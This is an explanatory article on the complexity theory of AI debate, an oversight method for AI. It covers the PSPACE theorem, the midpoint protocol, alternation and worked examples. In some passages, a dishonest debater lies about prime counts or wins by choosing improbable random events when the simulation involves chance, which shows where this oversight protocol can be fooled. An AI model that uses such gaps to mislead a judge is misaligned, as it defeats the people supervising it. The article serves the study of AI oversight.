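# Debate, interactive proofs and PSPACE: what complexity theory says about AI debate

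## Complexity classes and the debate game

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge weaker than either of them, and the judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a theorem from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The theorem concerns perfect debaters and belongs to a family of results, some decades older, about what a weak party can learn from strong parties it has no reason to trust.

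### The rules of the game

The simplest version of debate has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own victory as probable as possible.

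A human judge also needs a standard, and Irving and colleagues suggest a plainly worded instruction, such as to pick whichever debater made the most useful true statement. Only the judge's decision rewards honesty, so a debater has a reason to tell the truth only if the truth tends to win. The proposal therefore rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The debates are mainly for training, and afterwards a system can give its answer without a debate.

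"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali respectively. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might feel sure of the verdict after any of these statements and be wrong, so the debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

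This debate leaves out most of the relevant considerations, such as the beaches and the summer temperatures, because a debate follows only one path through the huge tree of possible points and replies. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii instead, she should lose, because by switching she concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. People trying to learn from each other don't follow this rule, which makes sense only for players who already have the best arguments and would have opened with Hawaii if it were the best answer.

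A judge needs this kind of help when an answer is too hard to check directly. People can perform some tasks, and a system can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done correctly, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. In harder cases, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, and so may the objection to it. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches something the judge can assess. For example, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but if two copies of the program play the game to its end, the novice can count the score.

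Mathematics now has many answers of this kind. One night in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 major open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he expected people to need a while to process them. The proof-checking program Lean can verify versions of some of the manuscripts, but most questions people ask AI systems have no such checker.

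### Problems, inputs and running time

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with a blank in it, such as "Is the number ___ prime?" Whatever fills the blank is the input, and its length, n, is the number of symbols needed to write it down. An algorithm decides the problem if it gives the right answer for every input. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ grow far faster. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

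These bounds are worst-case, so they must hold for the hardest input of each length. An algorithm that is fast on almost every input but slow on a few does not qualify. The bounds are also asymptotic: they describe how running time grows as inputs get longer, not how long any particular input takes. An algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps therefore counts as polynomial, though it is too slow to use. For the same reason, complexity theory can't classify chess on the ordinary board, which has only finitely many positions that a large enough table could cover. Theorists study chess on an n × n board instead.

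### The classes from P to R

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example, which route-planning software solves, is deciding whether there is a road route shorter than 300 kilometres between two towns.

NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Formally, there is a polynomial-time checker M such that the answer for input q is yes exactly when ∃x M(q, x) = 1, where ∃ means "there is" and x is a proof of polynomial length. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check 300 given names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. (Strictly, the size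 of the group has to be part of the input, because with the size fixed at 300, trying every group takes roughly n³⁰⁰ steps for n users, which is polynomial.) If no such group exists, there is no obvious short proof of the no-answer.

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP by adding alternations of "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). Its first level, Σ₁P, is NP itself. A problem in Σ₂P has the form ∃x ∀y M(q, x, y) = 1, and Σ₃P adds another "there is" at the end. For example, suppose a wiring diagram turns a lamp on for some settings of a row of switches and off for the rest. Deciding whether a diagram with half as many components could do the same is a problem in Σ₂P, because it asks whether *there is* a smaller diagram that agrees with the original *for all* settings. Proposing a diagram proves little by itself, but a single setting where it disagrees with the original is enough to refute it.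 The hierarchy contains every level with a fixed number of alternations. If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy equals P.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position on an n × n board, when the rules end the game after a polynomial number of moves. A program can explore every line of play one at a time and keep only the current line in memory. This works because an algorithm can reuse memory but not time, as Fortnow explained on Computational Complexity (2025). NP and the rest of the polynomial hierarchy are inside PSPACE for the same reason, since a program can try all the candidates for x and y in turn and write each over the last.

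EXP is the class of problems solvable in time at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. It contains PSPACE because a machine with m bits of memory has only about 2ᵐ possible states and loops forever if it repeats one, so any computation that finishes must do so within about 2ᵐ steps. Chess on an n × n board with no limit on the number of moves is in EXP, and mathematicians have proved that every algorithm for it needs exponential time.

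NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P. Its yes-answers have exponentially long proofs, which an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is the problem of deciding whether unlimited copies of a few square tile designs can cover a square floor N tiles wide, with all touching edges matching. The input is short, since a 30-digit number can describe an enormous floor, but the natural proof of a yes-answer is the complete layout.

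R contains every problem that some always-halting program can solve, with no limit on time or memory. One example is deciding whether statements about whole numbers hold when they involve only addition and comparison, such as the true statement that coins worth 3 and 5 can make up every amount from 8 upwards. Every algorithm for this problem takes at least doubly exponential time on the hardest statements. The halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, is outside R.

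Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ polynomial hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R

Theorists have proved little about which of these inclusions are strict, meaning that the larger class contains something the smaller one lacks. They know that P is smaller than EXP, NP is smaller than NEXP, and NEXP is smaller than R. All three results follow from the time hierarchy theorem, by which sufficiently more time always allows more problems to be solved. At least one of the four steps from P to EXP must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which. Even P = PSPACE has not been ruled out, as Beame noted in *PSPACE-completeness, Savitch's Theorem* (2016). That is still true after the AI-written proof in November 2026 of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional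 classes.

Most researchers believe that P, NP and PSPACE are all different, and debate is interesting only if they are right. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could solve every PSPACE problem alone. The theorem about debate would still be true, but the debaters would not expand the set of problems the judge could in principle solve.

### Reductions and quantified Boolean formulas

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every input for A into an input for B with the same answer. Anyone who can solve B quickly can then solve A quickly. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, so the complete problems are the hardest in the class. The mutual-friends problem is complete for NP. For PSPACE, Beame lists several complete problems of practical interest, including whether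 a computer system can ever reach a bad state and whether some sequence of allowed actions leads to a goal.

The standard complete problem for PSPACE is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula puts "there is" or "for all" in front of each of its variables, and each variable is a single bit, 1 for true and 0 for false. Peng, in *Space Complexity*, a set of university lecture slides from 2026, gives this one:

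∃x ∀y ∃z ((x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z))

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula is true exactly when there is a value of x such that, for both values of y, some value of z makes both brackets true.

A quantified formula can also be read as a game. *Other PSPACE-complete problems* (Barbosa, 2018) describes a version in which player E chooses the "there is" variables and player A chooses the "for all" variables, in the order in which they appear. E wins if the part in brackets is true, and A wins otherwise. In Peng's formula, E moves first and should choose x = 1, which makes the first bracket true. A then chooses y. If A picks 0, the second bracket is true, and if A picks 1, E makes it true with z = 1. E can therefore always win, so the formula is true. If E chose x = 0 instead, A could win by choosing y = 0, which makes the first bracket false. The result also depends on who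 chooses each variable. If the last quantifier were "for all", A would choose z as well and could win with y = 1 and z = 0.

A formula is true exactly when E has a winning strategy, a way of choosing that wins against every possible reply. An algorithm can find out whether E has one by trying both values of each variable in turn. With 100 variables it may have to examine 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but it needs to store little more than the 100 bits of the current one, which is why the problem is in PSPACE. Checking who won a finished game is far easier, because substituting the chosen bits into the formula and evaluating it takes polynomial time.

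Later results also use an oracle, a black box that answers any query of some fixed kind in a single step, however hard the answer would be to compute. Theorists use oracles to study what an algorithm could do if it didn't have to compute certain answers itself. In the theory of debate, an oracle can stand for human judgement.

### Replacing the human judge with an algorithm

Proving a theorem about a human judge requires a mathematical description of one, so Irving and colleagues replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, H, which reads the question and all the debaters' statements and outputs a single bit. For a yes-or-no question, Alice tries to make H output 1, for yes, and Bob tries to make it output 0. The debate settles a problem if Alice has a winning strategy whenever the true answer is yes and Bob has one whenever it is no. The formula game is a debate of this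 kind, with E as Alice, A as Bob and H evaluating the brackets. It is the core of the proof that debates with polynomially many statements can settle every problem in PSPACE.

Because H is arbitrary, the theorem lets the designer pick a new one for each problem. For Go, H can be a program that applies the rules and counts the score, and for formulas, a program that evaluates them. Human judges, however, bring the knowledge and habits they already have. H also gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same debate, never loses track of the argument, and is swayed by a confident tone only if its designer programmed it to be. The theorem does not depend on how closely people resemble such a judge.

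The theorem limits H to polynomial time but puts no limit on Alice and Bob's computing power. It also assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater uses the best strategy that exists, however much computation that takes. In the formula game, a debater may have to search an exponentially large tree before choosing a single bit. Irving and colleagues therefore call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They draw a narrower conclusion from the analogy, that a weak judge need not limit the system and that the limit could instead lie in the models and in people's ability to train them.

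## Why a polynomial-time judge of perfect debaters can decide PSPACE

The central theorem of "AI safety via debate" is that debates with polynomially many short statements and a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, assuming optimal play. For every problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose such a judge so that optimal play gives the right answer on every input. Conversely, if optimal play before such a judge decides a problem, that problem is in PSPACE.

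Irving and colleagues prove the theorem in two sentences by relying on the textbook result that deciding the truth of quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-complete. Most of the difficulty is in proving that result, and its proof also takes the form of a debate.

### From a question to a formula

Because the formula problem is PSPACE-complete, a polynomial-time reduction can turn any input q to any PSPACE problem into a formula that is true exactly when the answer for q is yes. The judge and both debaters compute that formula, and the debaters then play the formula game on it. Alice, who argues for yes, picks the "there is" bits, Bob picks the "for all" bits, and the judge evaluates the result.

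Alice can win if the formula is true, and Bob can win if it is false. These are the only two cases, because if Alice has no move that wins against every reply, then Bob has a winning reply to every move she could make. The same holds however many moves follow. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) relies on this fact to show that a close variant of the game is well defined.

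The judge can compute the formula and evaluate it in polynomial time. The number of statements has to grow with the length of the question, because a debate with a fixed number of rounds can decide only problems in a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### The midpoint protocol

The reduction must use a formula of polynomial length to encode a computation that may run for exponentially many steps, so it can't list the steps one by one. Instead, two players argue about the computation, and the judge checks a single step.

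A configuration of a computer is a complete snapshot of it at one moment: the contents of its memory, its internal state and its position in the data. Suppose that m bits are enough to write one down. By the counting argument that places PSPACE inside EXP, the computer takes at most 2ᵐ steps to reach the configuration that means "yes", if it ever reaches it. Alice claims that it does. The debate goes like this:

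1. Alice states the configuration halfway through the computation.
2. Her claim now has two parts, that the computer gets from the start to the midpoint in half the time, and from the midpoint to the end in the other half. Bob picks the part that he says is false.
3. Alice states the midpoint of that part, Bob picks a half again, and they continue until the part in dispute is a single step.
4. The judge checks whether the computer's program really leads from the configuration before that step to the configuration after it. If so, Alice wins.

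If Alice's original claim is true, she can state the real midpoint every time. Both halves are then true, so the last step passes the check whichever halves Bob chooses. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she states, because two true halves would make the claim true. Bob picks a false half each time, and Alice ends up defending a false claim about one step, which fails the check.

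With configurations of 1,000 bits, the computation could last about 10³⁰¹ steps, but the debate needs to halve it only 1,000 times. Each time, Alice states 1,000 bits and Bob states one, so the whole record is about a million bits long.

Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 8*, a set of notes for a university course, introduces this game first and then translates it into a formula. Let Ψᵢ(C, C′) mean that the computer can get from configuration C to configuration C′ in at most 2ⁱ steps. The obvious translation is:

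Ψᵢ(C, C′) = ∃v (Ψᵢ₋₁(C, v) ∧ Ψᵢ₋₁(v, C′))

Here v is the midpoint. This formula is correct but useless, because each level contains two copies of the level below and the length doubles every time. After m levels it is exponentially long. The remedy is to use "for all", which the obvious translation leaves out:

Ψᵢ(C, C′) = ∃v ∀x ∀y (((x = C ∧ y = v) ∨ (x = v ∧ y = C′)) ⇒ Ψᵢ₋₁(x, y))

The arrow ⇒ means "implies". Alice chooses v, and Bob chooses x and y, the two ends of the half he disputes. If Bob names a pair that is neither half, the condition on the left of the arrow fails, so the implication is automatically true and he loses. Each level now contains only one copy of the level below, so the length of the complete formula grows only as m². A program can therefore write it out in polynomial time, which proves that every problem in PSPACE reduces to deciding quantified formulas. Larry Stockmeyer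 and his adviser Albert Meyer first proved this in the 1970s, using techniques from an earlier theorem by Walter Savitch, according to *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a survey of Stockmeyer's work.

Debaters can also play the midpoint game directly, without any formula. Irving and colleagues suggest using it for simulations, such as those of a physical process, when the state of the process fits in polynomial memory and a single step is easy to check. They also see it as a general way to shorten arguments. An argument that seems to need a long chain of steps can become a short debate if one debater states what the first half establishes and the other chooses which half to discuss.

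The debaters do much more work than the judge. Alice may have no better way to find the true midpoint of a computation with 10³⁰¹ steps than to run half of it, and Bob needs similar computing power to know which half is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the 2018 protocol as one for computationally unbounded debaters, and theorists have since designed protocols for debaters with limited computing power.

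### Searching every debate with little memory

We can prove the converse by describing an ordinary program that uses only polynomial memory to work out who wins under optimal play. The method for deciding quantified formulas, which tries the combinations of bits one at a time, also works for debates with any polynomial-time judge.

Suppose it is Alice's turn to state a bit. The program first works out who would win if she said 0. It stores the one-bit result, erases the rest of its work, and uses the same memory to work out who would win if she said 1. Alice can win from this point if at least one result is a win for her. When it is Bob's turn, Alice can win only if both results are wins for her. When a transcript is complete, the program runs the judge's procedure to see who won. This is a depth-first search, which follows each line of play to the end before backing up to try the next.

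*Lecture 12* (Rao, 2018) bounds the memory needed to evaluate a quantified formula. If S(n) is the memory needed for a formula with n variables and length m, then S(n) = S(n − 1) + O(m), where O(m) is an amount at most proportional to m. The total is therefore O(m · n). For a debate, the program needs memory for the current transcript, one result for each turn, and the judge's procedure.

The same search finds the best move at every turn. A perfect debater therefore needs only polynomial memory, although it may need exponential time.

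The converse also rules out some problems. Fortnow describes one that Meyer and Stockmeyer studied in 1972. It concerns regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use to describe sets of strings, with an extra operation that squares a pattern, so seven nested squarings of "0" describe a row of 128 zeros. The problem is to decide whether a given pattern matches every possible string. Meyer and Stockmeyer proved that any program that does this needs exponential memory. The problem is therefore outside PSPACE, and no polynomially long debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle it, however capable the debaters are.

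### Alternating Turing machines

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), built this kind of game into a model of computation. They started from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a fixed program reads and writes symbols on a tape. An existing variant, the nondeterministic Turing machine, can have several possible next steps and accepts an input if at least one sequence of them leads to acceptance. Nondeterministic machines solve exactly the NP problems in polynomial time.

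An alternating Turing machine has two kinds of branching configurations. An existential configuration leads to acceptance if at least one of its successors does, and a universal one only if all of its successors do. Chandra and colleagues picture the machine starting a separate process for each possible next step, waiting for all of them to report success or failure, and combining the results by these rules. The original definition also allowed configurations that reverse the result of their successor, but Chandra and colleagues proved that a machine can do without them and be just as efficient.

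In the language of debate, Alice chooses the next step at an existential configuration and Bob chooses it at a universal one. The machine accepts if Alice has a winning strategy. Its running time is the length of the game, and its memory is what somebody following the game has to keep track of. Chandra and colleagues compared these machines with ordinary ones and found that alternation moves every class up by one place:

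| Limit on the alternating machine | Class of problems it solves |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic memory | P |
| Polynomial time | PSPACE |
| Polynomial memory | EXP |
| Exponential time | EXPSPACE (problems solvable with exponential memory) |

The debate theorem restates the equality between alternating polynomial time and PSPACE. The proof uses the midpoint game to turn an ordinary computation with memory S into an alternating one that takes time proportional to S², because there are about S halvings and writing down a configuration takes about S steps each time. In the other direction, it uses depth-first search to turn an alternating computation with time T into an ordinary one that needs memory only proportional to T.

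Alternating polynomial memory corresponds to a longer game, where each position is small but play can last exponentially many moves, as in chess on an n × n board with no move limit. An ordinary program can solve such a game in exponential time by listing every position. It first marks the finished positions as won or lost, then marks those from which a player can move directly to a win, and keeps working backwards until no mark changes. Chess programmers build endgame tables in a similar way.

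The proof that this longer game covers all of EXP needs a different debate. A computation that runs for exponential time may also fill an exponential amount of memory, so Alice can't state its configuration at the midpoint. Chandra and colleagues lay the computation out as a grid, with one row of symbols for each moment in time. Each symbol depends on only four symbols in the row before. Alice names a place in the grid where she claims the accepting state appears. She then states the four earlier symbols that produced it, Bob picks the one he thinks is false, and they repeat this one row back. If a symbol Alice states is false, at least one of the four she gives to explain it must also be false, so Bob can keep challenging false symbols until they reach the first row, where anyone can compare the symbol with the input. At any moment the players need to remember only a row number, a column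 number and a symbol. The debate may last for exponentially many rounds, though, so a polynomial-time judge could not follow all of it.

Complexity theorists had described the debate theorem well before anyone applied it to AI. In 2005 Fortnow explained alternation as a game in which two players take turns writing bits, and a fixed polynomial-time judge reads them and picks the winner. He noted that deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. Li and colleagues trace the idea to the 1981 paper. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to propose using the game to train AI systems, with a person as the judge.

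### Counting the primes up to 64

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers, which is easy to follow with small numbers. There are 18 primes up to 64, with 11 up to 32 and 7 above 32. Suppose the question is whether there are 19, and Alice says yes.

She has to say how many primes each half of the range contains, and her two counts must add up to 19. The true counts, 11 and 7, add up to 18, so the judge would rule against her if she gave them. At least one of her counts must therefore be false. The table follows one debate in which she always states one true count and one false one. The judge sees everything except the column of true counts.

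| Halving | Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 4 | 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 5 | 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 6 | 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

After six halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done six additions and one primality test, without counting the primes in any range.

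Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she would always have ended up claiming that some number is prime when it is not. If the question had been whether there are 18 primes, she could have given the true count for every range, and Bob would have had no false half to pick.

For all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, the debate takes only 100 halvings, and the judge still tests just one number. A polynomial-time algorithm can do that even for very large numbers. Counting the primes is much harder. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ steps here.

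### A new judge for every problem

The judge in the prime debate can add and test for primality, but it could not judge a debate about Go. The theorem shows only that each problem in PSPACE has some suitable judge.

A designer could use the same formula-evaluating judge for every question, but somebody would first have to translate each question into a formula. The translation above takes a program that solves the problem in polynomial memory and produces a formula describing how that program runs. The designer therefore needs a program that defines the right answer exactly, even if it may be far too slow to run. Such programs exist for Go and for counting primes, but nobody has one for choosing where to go on holiday.

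### What one path can prove

The prime debate examined one number out of 64, and its result was reliable only because Bob played well. If he had disputed the lower half in the first round, where Alice's count of 11 was correct, she could have told the truth from then on and won, and the judge would have accepted her false claim that there are 19 primes up to 64. If Bob chose halves at random against Alice's play in the table, he would have only a 1 in 64 chance of staying on the false claim through all six halvings. In the debate about numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, his chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

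*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) treats a strategy as part of the game tree. Alice's strategy contains one move wherever it is her turn and every possible reply wherever it is Bob's, and Bob's strategy is the reverse. The two strategies share exactly one path, which is the debate that takes place. If the debaters speak 50 bits each, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ paths and each strategy covers 2⁵⁰ of them, but the judge sees only the one they share.

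When both debaters play optimally, the winner is the one who could have beaten any opponent, so one path through the game tree determines the value of the whole tree. If either debater may have made a mistake, the path shows only who won that debate. Irving and colleagues compare the practical situation to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The winner is probably the stronger player, but one game does not prove it.

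### Simulations with random steps

The midpoint protocol works for simulations in which each state determines the next. Irving and colleagues point out that it fails when the steps involve chance. A dishonest Alice can then choose the random events herself, so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable.

A simple case is a simulation that tosses a coin 1,000 times and keeps a running count of heads. Alice is asked for a typical final count, which would be near 500. She claims 1,000, although the probability of that is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. She says the count was 500 after 500 tosses, and Bob has to choose a half to dispute, but neither half contains an impossible step. The dispute eventually narrows to one toss that came up heads, and the judge has no reason to object to that.

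This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns problems with a definite answer for every input. "Give a typical outcome" has no single definite answer, but Irving and colleagues note that it can have one if the question includes the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. Every step then has one correct result, and the midpoint protocol works as before. But the debaters now have to predict exactly what follows from that seed. In a chaotic system such as the weather, even a tiny error soon leads to a very different outcome, and Irving and colleagues expect that realistic AI systems could not learn to play this version.

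Irving and colleagues consider two other remedies. In the first, Bob points to a measurement that changes in an implausible way during the run. With the coin, he could point to the share of heads, which should settle near one half. They doubt that every simulation has such a measurement. In the second, Bob presents another run in which each step is equally plausible but which leads to a very different conclusion. This is good evidence that a single run can't answer the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same against an honest Alice whose run was typical, since almost any random process has rare runs with strange endings. They left open how to design a natural debate protocol for random simulations.

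## What a fixed number of rounds can settle

Debates with a fixed number of statements can settle exactly the problems at one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each extra statement moves them up a level. Irving and colleagues set out this correspondence in a table and pair each level with a machine learning method:

| Statements | Result of optimal play | Class | Learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
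| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

With no statements, the judge H answers the question alone. With one statement, Alice offers a proof and H checks it, which is the definition of NP. With two, Bob can reply to Alice.

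The last column is based on what each method needs from H. In supervised learning, a model learns from correct answers. If H supplies them, the model can match H but can't do better, except by averaging out H's random errors. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and H rewards the good ones, so the model can find answers that H could recognise but not produce. In a game, a second model looks for flaws that H would miss.

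This pairing is loose. Supervised learning can use answers that H could not compute. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and label the product with its factors, but there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for factoring the product on an ordinary computer. Programs that master Go by playing themselves belong in the last row, but they learn by reinforcement. The classes also describe only optimal play, so the table doesn't show how much another round would help in an experiment.

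In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for largely ignoring the learning problem. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and get one verdict after each debate. They find cases where opposing debaters can never learn to give the right answers, but cooperating debaters can after a constant number of mistakes.

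### A debate about the smallest formula

The earlier example of a lamp and its wiring diagram shows what a second statement adds. Suppose the lamp has three switches, x, y and z, and is on when this formula is true:

(x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z)

Switches appear four times in the formula. The question is whether an equivalent formula can use them at most three times. Alice says yes and gives x ∧ (y ∨ z). Bob then has to name a setting of the switches for which the two formulas give different results. They give the same result for all eight settings, so Alice wins.

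If the limit is two mentions, the answer is no, because the lamp depends on all three switches. Suppose Alice states x ∧ y. Bob replies with x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, where the original formula turns the lamp on and Alice's leaves it off. The judge evaluates both formulas on that setting and declares Bob the winner. With 100 switches there would be 2¹⁰⁰ settings, but the judge would still check only one.

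Bob's reply matters because the input is short compared with the number of settings. Allender, Holden and Kabanets discuss a version in which the input lists the output for every setting. That version is in NP, so one statement from Alice is enough, because the judge can check her circuit against the whole list in time polynomial in the list's length.

*The complexity of formula minimization* (Buchfuhrer, 2008) says that problems of this kind inspired Meyer and Stockmeyer to define the polynomial hierarchy in the early 1970s. Theorists long conjectured that finding the smallest formula was complete for Σ₂P. Buchfuhrer proved this for a looser kind of reduction, which allows several questions about formula size, each chosen using the earlier answers. *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) presents a proof, found by the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1,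 that a single question is enough. A designer can therefore turn any two-statement debate into one about formula size, where the judge only has to count mentions and compare two formulas on one setting.

Schaefer and Umans (2008) list more than 80 problems that are complete for the second level or higher. One at the third level is to decide whether a network has a node within, say, two links of every other node. The network is so large that the input gives only a short description of its links. Alice names a central node, Bob names one that he says is too far from it, and Alice gives a route of at most two links between them.

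### Who speaks first

ΣₖP is the class of problems that debates with k statements can settle when Alice, who argues for yes, speaks first. If Bob speaks first, the class is ΠₖP, and its formulas begin with "for all".

The order of speaking can change who wins. Suppose Bob has to speak first in the debate about formulas with two mentions, so he must name a setting before he sees Alice's formula. If he names x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, she can reply with x ∧ z, which also turns the lamp on. Whatever setting he names, some formula with two mentions gives the right result there, so Alice wins even though the true answer is no.

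For the opposite question, whether a formula is already as short as possible, Bob should speak first. He argues that it isn't by proposing a shorter formula, and Alice looks for a setting of the variables where the two formulas give different values. This problem is in Π₂P.

If the wrong debater speaks first, adding one statement fixes the order, because the judge can ignore the first statement. Both ΣₖP and ΠₖP are therefore inside Σₖ₊₁P, and PSPACE doesn't depend on who speaks first. In AI debate, however, the first speaker may be defending either answer. Lechner and colleagues therefore consider problems that are in both Σ and Π at the same level, so that the first speaker can defend whichever answer is right.

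### If the hierarchy collapsed

The hierarchy collapses, meaning it stops growing at some level, if ΣₖP equals ΠₖP for even one k. Suppose Alice opens a debate with k + 1 statements. After her first statement, Bob opens the k-statement debate that remains. If the two classes are equal, the designer can replace that remaining debate with a k-statement debate that Alice opens, using a different judge. Alice now speaks twice in a row, so she can combine her two statements into one, which leaves k statements in total. Repeating the argument shortens a debate of any fixed length to k statements, so allowing more than k would not let debates settle any more problems.

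Even if the hierarchy collapsed, a number of rounds that grows with the question might still help. Each shortening of a debate can make the statements polynomially longer, so repeating it a growing number of times could make them exponentially long. A collapse therefore would not prove that the hierarchy equals PSPACE. But if the two were equal, the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding quantified formulas would be at some level k, so the hierarchy would collapse to that level.

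Most researchers doubt that the polynomial hierarchy collapses, but a proof that it doesn't would also prove P ≠ NP, since P = NP would collapse every level to P. In December 2026, Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by a person or a machine.

Some of the evidence against a collapse comes from what would cause one. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the hierarchy collapses if NP-complete problems have polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length, however hard the circuits are to find. In a debate over a Π₂P problem, Bob states x and Alice must reply with a suitable y. If a small circuit could find y for every x, Alice could state the circuit first. Bob would then state x, and the judge would run the circuit and check the y it produced. Every Π₂P problem would then be in Σ₂P, and two statements would be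 enough for the whole hierarchy. Later papers, most recently *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* (2026), showed that the same assumption collapses the hierarchy to smaller classes.

### Fewer rounds, longer statements

Debaters can save rounds by making longer statements. In the debate about counting primes, a range of 2⁶⁰ numbers takes 60 halvings. Alice could instead split the range into 1,024 parts and state a count for each, and Bob would pick one part to dispute. Because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, six such rounds narrow the dispute to a single number. (A round here includes both Alice's statement and Bob's reply.)

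| Parts in each split | Rounds | Counts Alice states in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 6,144 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 2 | About 2 billion |
| 2⁶⁰ | 1 | About 10¹⁸ |

The midpoint protocol can also use fewer rounds if the statements are longer. For the computation with 1,000-bit configurations, Alice could state 1,023 intermediate configurations at a time instead of one. This would reduce the number of rounds from 1,000 to 100, but each of her statements would be about a million bits long.

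However, six rounds are not enough for every range. With r rounds, a range of 2ⁿ numbers must be split into 2^(n/r) parts each round. For n = 600, six rounds would need about 10³⁰ parts each, while using 1,024 parts per round would take 60 rounds. If statements must have polynomial length, this method reduces the number of rounds only by a factor proportional to log n, so the number of rounds still grows with n. A judge who can question the debaters in private can use fewer rounds.

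### Exact counting and Toda's theorem

Toda's theorem (1991) is a reason to doubt that any protocol with a fixed number of statements can solve the hardest counting problems, such as counting the variable settings that make a formula true. It shows that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for such counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

The proof begins by turning "Is there a solution?" into "Is the number of solutions odd?" It does this by randomly discarding possible settings of the formula's variables, using a method due to Valiant and Vazirani. If the formula has no solutions, none remain, so the number is even. If it has at least one, exactly one remains with probability at least 1/(8(m + 1)), where m is the number of variables. For 100 variables this is about 1 in 800, so the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is below 1 in 200,000. The proof extends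 this method to every level of the hierarchy, combines the resulting odd-or-even questions into one, and then uses exact counting to remove the randomness. *Almost-⊕P = BP·⊕P and a Random-Oracle Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2026) gives a new proof of the first part in which a single random oracle supplies the random choices for every level.

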